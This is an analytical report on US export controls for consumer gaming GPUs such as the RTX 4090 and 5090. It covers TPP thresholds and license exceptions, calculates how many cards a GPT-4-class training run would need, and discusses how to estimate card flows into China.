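# Monitoring Consumer GPU Flows to Countries of Concern and Detecting Their Use in Large AI Training

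## What consumer GPUs are and how US export rules treat them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Consumer GPUs are graphics cards sold for personal computers, mainly to people who play games. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are among the fastest. Developers train most large AI models on data-center GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, which go into servers. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, also restricts exports of the fastest consumer cards, but on easier terms.

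Under those easier terms, a country that cannot freely buy H100s could collect gaming cards and train AI models on them. Gaming cards cost far less than data-center GPUs and are sold through shops and distributors. To detect this, an agency, a manufacturer or an outside researcher needs to know how many cards enter the country, who holds them, and whether the holders run them together.

### Why games and AI need the same arithmetic

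To draw a scene, a graphics card multiplies the coordinates of millions of points by small tables of numbers (matrices) to work out where each point falls on the screen. Then it calculates a color for every pixel. Almost none of these calculations depends on the result for a neighboring point or pixel, so thousands of small processing cores can do them at the same time.

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, needs much the same thing. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a large matrix of adjustable values, called parameters. The core of AI computation reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors, and the parallel design of GPUs makes them better suited to this than a computer's general-purpose processor (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The elementary step is the multiply-accumulate,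 which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total.

In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation. Each core in the first version performed 64 multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle. A year later Nvidia added Tensor Cores to gaming cards, where they sharpen and enlarge the image. A fast gaming card therefore contains the circuits that AI developers want, and gaming cards cannot be distinguished from AI chips by the type of arithmetic alone.

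### Training, inference and fine-tuning

To train a model, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. The largest models need thousands of GPUs for a single run, and these GPUs have to exchange their adjustments constantly, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the speed of each GPU.

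Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question, and it does not change the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, often changing only a small fraction of the parameters.

Running, fine-tuning and fully training a model require very different amounts of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes (GB), which fits on one RTX 4090 with its 24 GB. Full training by a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must also store the adjustments and some running averages. The total is 112 GB, which requires five RTX 4090s just to hold these values. A hobbyist can still fine-tune the same model on one card by using methods that change few parameters. Evidence that someone in China uses gaming cards "for AI" therefore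 means little until it is clear which activity is involved.

### How consumer and data-center GPUs differ

The main differences are in memory, links, physical form and price. Data-center GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor. Desktop cards still use GDDR memory, which, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, is cheaper and slower. Nvidia's published specifications give a sense of the gap:

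| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 (server module) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 32 GB GDDR7 | 80 GB HBM3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Fastest link to other cards, both directions | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second, trillions | 661 | 838 | 1,979 |
| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | tens of thousands of dollars |

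The two gaming cards differ most from the H100 in how they connect to other GPUs. H100s in a server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated GPU connection, while the gaming cards have only the general-purpose slot on the computer's main board. The gaming cards are also bulky, with their own fans, and fit badly into dense server racks.

Consumer GPUs can still be used for AI. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined whether they could replace data-center GPUs in China. According to the paper, a high-end consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU, and its theoretical performance per dollar is three to six times higher. IAPS expected data-center GPUs to be about three times as fast as consumer GPUs on large training jobs in 2025, and about five times as fast by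 2035. It judged the other obstacles, such as driver software, physical form and lack of support, manageable with a substantial engineering effort. News reports had already described Chinese workshops doing some of this work, rebuilding gaming cards with more memory or a shape better suited to servers.

Nvidia's driver license also forbids using many of its consumer cards in data centers, but this is a private contract term and does not affect export law.

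### Control number 3A090 and the TPP calculation

US export rules give each type of controlled item a classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an older definition with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. It also added matching paragraphs, ending in ".z", to nine other entries so that chips remain controlled when they are built into other products.

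According to a survey of more than 900 AI chip products by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS decides how to treat a chip based on its total performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

Total processing performance (TPP) has a simple formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each step. Data sheets normally count both already, so one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, without doubling the result. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS uses the theoretical maximum, which, as CSET notes, a chip will rarely reach in real work.

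The TPP calculation uses a chip's "dense" speed, but Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high in its data sheets. Recent Nvidia chips reach the higher speed only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern, which lets them skip half the work.

For the RTX 4090, Nvidia's dense figure is about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

At 16 bits the card runs at half the speed, and the answer is the same. For the RTX 5090 Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second. That is a 4-bit figure with the shortcut included, so the dense figure is 1,676:

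1,676 × 4 ≈ 6,704

Multiplying the headline number by 8 gives nearly 27,000, which is four times too high. The correct calculation gives about 15,800 for the H100.

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of less powerful chips. BIS exempts chips that are not for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800, so gaming cards below that threshold need no authorization under 3A090 for export to China. The RTX 4090 exceeds the threshold by about 10 percent and the RTX 5090 by about 40 percent, so both need authorization.

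### The "designed or marketed" test

Once a chip's TPP reaches 4,800, its treatment depends on whether it was "designed or marketed" for data centers. This test is based on the maker's purpose and sales material, not the chip's performance. Nvidia uses the same basic chip design in the RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a server card with twice the memory, no fans of its own and a TPP of almost 5,900. The L40S counts as a data-center product and needs an individual license for China. The RTX 4090 qualifies for a license exception, which lets an exporter ship a controlled item without an individual license under certain conditions.

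### The notified license exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 740* sets out this exception, called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in § 740.8 (text current in December 2025). It covers exports to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in any of these countries, wherever they operate. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. BIS then either confirms that the exporter may use the exception or requires a license application. IAPS therefore describes the exception as discretionary.

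The notification is of some interest for monitoring, because of what the exporter must declare:

- the TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth of the item
- documents that show how the maker designed and marketed it
- all approvals for the same end user in the past 12 months
- whether the items will go into a computing cluster and, if so, the cluster's total TPP and whether outside parties will use it

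BIS thus asks about AI use before export. According to its *License exceptions* guidance, an exporter may name only one end user and one ultimate consignee in each notification, and a distributor may not be a party. This works for a sale to a company with a known address but poorly for retail, since most gaming cards pass through distributors to thousands of people the exporter never meets.

A companion exception in the same section, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers transfers within China. Only NAC requires notifying BIS, so the first Chinese owner of an RTX 5090 can sell it to a second without BIS being notified, unless another rule forbids the particular buyer or use.

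### Which countries the rules cover

BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China for these purposes and adds Macau by name.

Among D:5 countries, the NAC exception matters mainly for China. BIS bars nearly all license exceptions for Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria, and for goods that need a license under the sanctions on Russia and Belarus. Exporting an RTX 4090 to Moscow therefore requires an individual license, so finding many new ones there is good reason to suspect diversion. New RTX 4090s found in Shanghai could have arrived legally.

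License requirements also apply to country groups D:1, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up on national security grounds, and D:4, which concerns missile technology and includes much of the Middle East. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers in these five countries are exempt if they have a US parent company and the exporter files reports. As of December 2025, the ACA exception let exporters ship consumer cards to any country outside D:5 and Macau without notifying BIS, provided the buyer was not headquartered in D:5 or Macau.

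### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

The rules have changed considerably in two years. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A separate due-diligence rule, also from January 2025, changed the license requirement in 3A090, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected that change a month later. The Diffusion Rule had also amended § 740.8, and the November 2026 rule amends part 740 again, so exporters should check the current wording before relying on the details of NAC or ACA.

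In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began using memory bandwidth, which exporters already had to declare in a NAC notification, as a limit in its review of license applications for AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a license for China or Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS now reviews those applications case by case, and exporters must meet conditions that include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers. The change was aimed at Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. The RTX 4090 and 5090 are far below both limits, but the limits apply only to the review of license applications and do not change the 4,800 TPP threshold.

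BIS can also impose limits by letter to a single company. These letters do not appear in the published rules, so anyone who reads only the rules could misjudge whether a card may go to China. A letter that Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 required a license for the H20, a data-center chip with a TPP of about half the 4,800 threshold, and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Intel reportedly told Chinese customers that month that the memory bandwidth limit was 1,400 GB/s, which the RTX 5090 exceeds.

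Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That amounts to about 2,270 RTX 4090s, 1,790 RTX 5090s or 760 H100s. This threshold is the closest the rules come to an official view of how much computing power is a concern, but it does not show whether that many gaming cards could train a large model efficiently.

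### The monitoring task

In 2024, IAPS advised BIS to keep the "designed or marketed" test for the time being, even though gaming cards can do AI work. It accepted that the rule should eventually depend on what a chip can do, but it considered a precise technical definition very hard to write in a form that chip designers could not get around, and it knew of no proposal that was good enough.

According to CSET, after the October 2022 controls Nvidia disabled links and processing cores to make slower chips that it could sell in China, including a gaming card. Any new numerical limit would prompt the same response. A stricter limit would also cover ordinary gaming cards, because they share so much with AI chips.

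IAPS recommended monitoring instead of a new definition. It said BIS should continuously track the flow of consumer GPUs to countries of concern and assess "whether they are used for large AI workloads", meaning training that needs thousands of cards working together. IAPS also wanted BIS to act on the results by refusing the exception to companies on its restricted lists and for any future card that proves highly suitable for such workloads.

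The drawback of waiting is that monitoring finds a problem only after the cards have left, when nobody can recall them. IAPS's simulations suggested that a well-resourced buyer could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. According to IAPS, a buyer's interest in doing so would depend mostly on the alternatives, above all China's own AI chips. Those alternatives have changed since 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the loosening of the rules could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, which ought to make gaming cards less attractive. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite reports that Beijing approves imports of foreign chips only selectively. If Chinese firms cannot get H200s, gaming cards regain some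 of their appeal. The 2024 estimates cannot settle how attractive the cards are now, which is a reason to keep measuring.

IAPS's recommendation covers both where the cards go and what they are used for, which need different evidence. The cards can be counted and traced through production, shipments, customs records, serial numbers and resale. Evidence of how owners connect and run them, if there is any, comes from things like power use, network equipment and published research. Tang and Tran argue that control over use now matters about as much as control over movement. They also warn that use is much harder to verify inside China, where owners can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

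Whether consumer GPUs reach a country of concern and whether they are used for large AI training are separate questions, and the answer to one can mislead about the other. A chain of internet cafés in Chengdu may legally buy a thousand RTX 5090s and use them all for games. A data center in Malaysia may rent another thousand, which never enter China, to a Chinese company that trains models on them every night.

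## Calculating how many cards a large training run needs

A thousand RTX 5090s, the number in each of these examples, are too few to train a large model in a reasonable time. In 100 days of steady work they would perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of what it took to train a model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-4. A monitor therefore cannot tell whether there is a problem just by counting the gaming cards in a country. It is more useful to compare the number of cards one owner can run together with the number a large training run needs.

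### The formula

The number of cards follows from a short formula:

cards = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × time)

Developers estimate the total FLOP by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying by six. Two of the six operations run the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust its parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at about this level. In the AI Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, BIS set the threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

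Peak speed is the easiest input to get wrong. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and lists the card's peak as 209.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 419 trillion at 8 bits and 1,676 trillion at 4 bits. The 8-bit figure is half the 838 trillion in Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia makes the card's Tensor Cores run at half speed when they keep running totals at 32-bit precision, which developers normally want in training so that rounding errors do not build up.

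The slowdown also means that TPP, the measure in the export rules, understates the H100's advantage in training. The RTX 5090's TPP of about 6,700 is based on its 4-bit speed. Its 16-bit training speed would give a TPP of only half that, while the H100 reaches its full TPP at 16 bits. An H100 equals about 2.4 RTX 5090s by TPP but 4.7 by 16-bit training speed.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves in practice. Cards lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. At 30 percent utilization, a 10²⁵ FLOP run that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs:

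10²⁵ ÷ (210 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 8,640,000) ≈ 18,400 cards

Each card has a rated power of 575 watts, so together they would draw about 10.6 megawatts. The whole site would draw more, because the servers' processors, the network and the cooling also need power. At the launch price of $1,999 each, the cards alone would cost about $37 million.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs ten times as many cards and ten times the power. The result also moves in inverse proportion to utilization:

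| Utilization | RTX 5090s for 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | Power of the cards | RTX 5090s for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Power of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55,200 | 31.8 MW | 552,000 | 318 MW |
| 20% | 27,600 | 15.9 MW | 276,000 | 159 MW |
| 30% | 18,400 | 10.6 MW | 184,000 | 106 MW |
| 40% | 13,800 | 7.9 MW | 138,000 | 79 MW |
| 50% | 11,000 | 6.4 MW | 110,000 | 64 MW |

Utilization can also be low on data-center GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady training on Nvidia's recent B300, and 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts are included. At 18 percent, the 10²⁵ run would need about 30,700 RTX 5090s.

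Training time matters just as much. An owner willing to wait a year needs only about 5,000 cards at 30 percent utilization. Large training therefore has no fixed minimum number of cards, and any threshold relies on a guess about how long the owner will wait.

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule amounts to about 1,790 RTX 5090s. By the same formula, that many cards at 30 percent utilization would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days and would need almost three years to reach 10²⁵. The threshold is therefore about a tenth of the number of gaming cards needed for a GPT-4-class run in 100 days, though this margin will matter less as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

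### What slows gaming cards down in large training

Memory is the first obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 GB for full training before it processes any text. That fills 50 RTX 5090s or 20 H100s. The cards must also store the intermediate results of each layer, called activations, until they have calculated the adjustments to the parameters. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a model with 8 billion parameters, the activations for a single text of 16,000 tokens take up 68 GB, more than two RTX 5090s can hold together.

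Developers therefore have to divide the model or the data among many cards, and the cards then have to exchange results. How much they exchange depends on the method:

- In tensor parallelism, several cards share the arithmetic of each layer and exchange results inside every layer.
- In data parallelism, each card or group of cards has its own copy of the model, works on different examples, and combines its adjustments with those of the others after every step.
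- In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next card, much like an assembly line.

Tensor parallelism works well on H100s with fast links but badly on gaming cards. Pipeline parallelism needs the least traffic between cards, but cards sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and whenever one stage is slower than the rest.

Slow links between gaming cards slow down training. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training software for such cards, tests a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s and on four L40S cards, the server version of the same chip. The L40S cards were 1.3 to 2.3 times faster, depending on the setting. Changing how data was copied between cards made the RTX 4090s about 50 percent faster but hardly changed the speed of the L40S cards, so much of the gap came from communication.

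Part of the handicap comes from Nvidia's driver software, not the card. The driver stops gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data must pass through the server's main memory. Luo, Cui and colleagues lifted this restriction with a modified driver, which raised the rate at which eight cards could combine their adjustments from 14.8 to 27.3 GB per second. Nvidia does not support such changes, but the same training also works with the standard driver, more slowly. A monitor therefore should not rely on the driver to keep gaming cards out of training clusters.

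Removing the heat from this many cards takes space and money. Eight RTX 5090s in one server give off up to 4.6 kilowatts, and 18,400 cards would fill 2,300 such servers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *MEPipe* that two RTX 4090s do about the work of one A100, an older data-center GPU, but the pair is rated at 900 watts and the A100 at 400. Even so, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the A100's lower electricity use would take about 24 years to make up for its higher purchase price.

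More cards also mean more breakdowns. Sun and colleagues start from a failure about every 12 hours in a cluster of a thousand A100s, and estimate that failures would take up less than 5 percent of the running time of a thousand RTX 4090s. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 18,400 cards would have a failure roughly every 40 minutes. Large clusters can fail less often than that. Meta's Llama 3 405B run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. The gaming-card clusters in published studies are far too small to provide a comparable figure.

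### How software compensates

Most of the recent progress comes from software that saves memory or bandwidth by using more of something plentiful. The simplest method is to discard activations and recalculate them when needed. According to Sun and colleagues, this cuts the memory for activations by 90 percent and adds a third to the computation. Luo, Gao and colleagues found that recalculating a layer on an RTX 4090 was still 2.4 to 5.8 times faster than fetching its stored activations from main memory.

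MEPipe, Sun and colleagues' system, cuts each training text into slices and sends them through the pipeline separately. The cards can then start on the adjustments earlier and store fewer activations at once. Using four slices cut peak activation memory by more than 70 percent without adding traffic between cards.

RoundPipe instead keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each group of layers to whichever card is next in turn. Because no card is assigned a fixed part of the model, a slow layer no longer delays the whole pipeline. This requires a lot of main memory, at least 650 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model.

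Luo, Cui and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for 72 percent of the computation. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this made training 1.36 times faster than using 16-bit numbers alone, with a very small loss in quality.

### Measured speeds

With MEPipe, 64 RTX 4090s trained Llama models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters about as fast as 32 A100s. A training step on the 13-billion-parameter model took 5.9 seconds on the 4090s and 6.1 seconds on the A100s. Sun and colleagues price a server with eight RTX 4090s at $30,000 and one with eight A100s at $150,000, so the 4090 cluster cost $240,000 and the A100 cluster cost $600,000.

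On a server with eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe fine-tuned models at least 76 percent as fast as the best existing software did on eight A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. The RTX 4090 server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16. This result is for fine-tuning on one machine, and the paper only proposes extending the method to a cluster.

Luo, Cui and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s for ten days and then 96 for another seven. The run took 22,514 card-hours and cost about $6,900 at their rate of $0.31 per card-hour, which spreads the cost of hardware and electricity over five years. At six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about one six-hundredth of 10²⁵.

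Published utilization figures are hard to compare. Luo, Cui and colleagues report 73 percent and Sun and colleagues 35 percent, but Sun and colleagues divide by a peak speed that the RTX 4090 cannot reach with 32-bit running totals, which they used. Measured against half that peak, their result would be about 70 percent. The speed per card avoids this trouble, and it can go straight into the formula:

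| Basis | Speed per card, trillion operations per second | Cards for 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | Power of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak | 63 | 18,400 | 10.6 MW |
| Sun and colleagues: 64 RTX 4090s, 13 billion parameters | 116 | 10,000 | 4.5 MW |
| Luo, Cui and colleagues: 96 RTX 5090s, 2 billion parameters | 192 | 6,000 | 3.5 MW |
| Luo, Cui and colleagues: 24 RTX 5090s, 2 billion parameters | 238 | 4,900 | 2.8 MW |

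The lower rows are probably too optimistic for a large run. A 2-billion-parameter model fits on a handful of cards, but each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model needs at least 50, which have to exchange far more data. Speed per card already fell by 19 percent when Luo, Cui and colleagues went from 24 cards to 96.

Sun and colleagues imitated larger clusters by giving their 64 cards smaller batches of text, which makes it harder to keep a pipeline full. At the batch size representing 2,048 cards, an older scheduling method left the pipeline idle 47 percent of the time even in its fastest setting. MEPipe was up to 1.86 times faster than such methods, but the 64-card test could not reproduce the network traffic among hundreds of servers.

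Still, a skilled team might manage with half of the 18,400 cards or fewer, so a monitor who waits for a cluster of that size could miss the training run.

On the same inputs, running 18,400 RTX 5090s for 100 days would cost roughly $14 million at $0.31 per card-hour. About 3,900 H200s could do the same work at the same utilization for about $37 million, at the $4.00 per card-hour that Luo, Cui and colleagues found on a rental platform. This comparison somewhat favors the gaming cards because the rental price includes the provider's profit and the $0.31 does not.

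### Training across many sites

An owner could spread the cards across several buildings. If training worked well over the ordinary internet, a monitor looking for a 10-megawatt site would miss the run.

Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, provide the best evidence on gaming cards. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer-owned machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Most of the machines had consumer GPUs and ordinary internet connections, and they could join or leave at any time, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the run. The system divides the model into seven pipeline stages and compresses the data passed between them about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage occasionally average a small part of their parameters in the background, instead of waiting for each other at every step.

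The run reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. If that ratio held for a much larger run, the number of cards needed would rise from 18,400 to about 29,000. Size is the bigger problem, because the run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and the network would have to work about 130 times faster to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

Larger runs of this kind have used data-center GPUs. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet, using more compute than any earlier run on globally distributed hardware. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants each contributed eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs. The run is evidence about training over slow links between sites, but not about training on gaming cards, because the B200s within each site had fast links.

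*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, gives Epoch's range for these runs as 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The newsletter also cites an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for the largest active network, Templar, which belongs to the developer of Covenant-72B. At that speed, the network would perform almost 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, not far from a GPT-4-class run. But 160 B200s have a combined 16-bit peak of less than half that speed, so either the network contained many more machines than the Covenant-72B run used or the estimate is too high.

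For now, a large training run on gaming cards would most likely need a few big sites with good networks. Spreading the cards across more sites makes the cluster harder to detect but requires more cards, and no dispersed run has yet come close to combining 18,400 gaming cards.

### The IAPS scenarios

In 2024, IAPS asked how many cards a determined buyer in China could collect. It ran simulations of stockpiling through 2035, and it judged the technical side by reviewing the literature and interviewing experts in distributed computing. There were three scenarios:

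- In the baseline scenario, the buyer imports cards legally and avoids provoking stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and policy on gaming cards stayed much the same.
- In the massive investment scenario, the buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably trigger a response from BIS, and used it as an upper bound.
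- In the improved enforcement scenario, the buyer has less access to legal imports and must get some of the cards through illicit trade.

IAPS thought better policy and enforcement could cut its estimate of hundreds of thousands to millions of cards over ten years to about a third. Even with that reduction, it expected the cards to provide enough compute to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as it anticipated at the time for GPT-5. It did not expect the stockpile to keep up with the frontier, and estimated that it would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips.

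The forecasts about GPT-4 and the frontier are both consistent with the formula. At 30 percent utilization, 100,000 RTX 5090s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 18 days. For the frontier, Epoch compared the largest internet-wide run with xAI's Grok 4, and a thousand times the internet-wide run is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Performing that much computation in 100 days would take 1.1 million RTX 5090s, which would draw more than 600 megawatts, so only the upper part of IAPS's range would be enough.

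Later measurements show smaller gaps between data-center GPUs and gaming cards than the threefold gap IAPS expected for large models in 2025. In tests by Sun and colleagues, an A100 did the work of 1.9 RTX 4090s. The 21 percent utilization in the *Beam Model Technical Report* corresponds to about 470 trillion operations per second on a B300. That is 2.5 times what Luo, Cui and colleagues got from each of 96 RTX 5090s, though with a different model and different arithmetic. But the B300's peak 16-bit speed is almost 11 times the RTX 5090's, so the fivefold gap that IAPS forecast for 2035 could arrive much sooner if developers learn to use the newest chips better.

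In 2024, IAPS concluded from news reports that Chinese groups were probably using gaming cards for small and moderate AI workloads. Luo, Cui and colleagues now provide firmer evidence by reporting their own use of RTX 5090s. They chose these cards for their low cost, and because policy and cost had put Nvidia's newest data-center GPUs out of reach. A Chinese investment firm helped supply the computing power. But they used 96 cards, far fewer than the thousands a large training run would need, so their result does not show that anyone in China trains large models on gaming cards.

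The alternatives to gaming cards have changed more than the cards themselves. BIS reviews H200 exports case by case, a policy that Tang and Tran describe as trading strict exclusion for managed access, so Chinese buyers may be able to get H200s instead. A buyer who can get 3,900 H200s has little reason to assemble 18,400 gaming cards. Smuggled chips are another alternative. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. A million RTX 5090s have the 16-bit speed of about 210,000 H100s, less than a third of that total.

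The condition that IAPS stressed most was China's supply of its own chips. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot produce AI chips at scale because export controls restrict the equipment for making them. IFP wrote this while arguing against the sale of another Nvidia chip to China, so it had an interest in presenting domestic supply as weak. If IFP is right, though, a stockpile of gaming cards would be worth more to China than IAPS assumed.

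### Do gaming cards matter enough to monitor?

IAPS concluded that the potential compute was large enough to warrant monitoring by BIS. Two other works would exempt most gaming cards, for quite different reasons.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a future international agreement under which AI chips would carry a tamper-resistant processor that verifies how owners use them. They think countries could probably exempt consumer GPUs, because there are too few of these cards for a stockpile to matter and a buyer would become more conspicuous as its share grew. They expect intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors to notice quickly if a state or a large company used gaming cards at scale. They also doubt that anyone will ever train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers.

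The argument from scarcity holds for frontier runs but not for smaller ones. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need more than a million cards. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 18,400 or fewer, a small part of even the lower end of IAPS's range, and purchases of that size would be much less noticeable. The argument from detection depends on inspectors, who would exist under the agreement that Aarne and Petrie imagine but have no access to Chinese data centers today. Pluralis's results with 330 machines are so far consistent with their doubts about home computers, but such runs have grown quickly, so those doubts may not hold in the future.

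Their exemption also depends on reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one actor from stockpiling them for clusters. They suggest asking distributors at random to prove that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. This is a form of monitoring, so their position is closer to IAPS's than the word "exempted" suggests.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, proposes excluding consumer-scale compute from many kinds of oversight, in part to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. They argue that only large companies, not individuals, university labs or start-ups, operate at the scale of concern. The formula supports this claim, since one RTX 5090 at 30 percent utilization would need about 5,000 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the 96 cards at Tsinghua would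 need 17 years at the speed Luo, Cui and colleagues measured.

Whether compute is consumer-scale depends on how much of it an owner has, not on whether the GPUs are consumer products. An owner with 18,400 gaming cards in one cluster is not operating at consumer scale. If a government exempted small holdings, it would spare nearly everyone who plays games and give up almost no oversight. If it exempted consumer GPUs in any quantity, it would also exempt clusters that could train a GPT-4-class model.

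IAPS's own case also has a weak point, because its simulations assume that a single buyer collects the cards. Hundreds of thousands of cards spread among as many gamers pose no threat of large training, and a buyer who gathers cards over ten years will end up with many slow ones. The threat depends largely on how concentrated ownership is. If 200,000 RTX 5090s entered a country and one owner got 9 percent of them, that owner could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 100 days.

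## Estimating how many cards reach a country

The figure of 200,000 cards in that example is invented. Neither Nvidia nor any government publishes how many RTX 5090s enter China, so anyone who wants the number has to estimate it. One approach starts with worldwide shipments of graphics cards and narrows them to one model in one country. Another converts the value that traders declare to customs into a number of cards.

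### Worldwide shipments

Most public figures on graphics-card shipments come from one market research firm, Jon Peddie Research. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, reports that 44.8 million boards shipped in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

The 2025 total fits Jon Peddie Research's quarterly figures reasonably well. *Global add-in board market $8.8 billion in Q3’25* (2025) reports 12.0 million boards for the third quarter, and the trade news site I-Connect007 relays 11.5 million for the fourth. The firm's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives the growth rate over the following year, which implies about 11.7 million for the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting these three quarters from the total leaves 9.6 million for the first.

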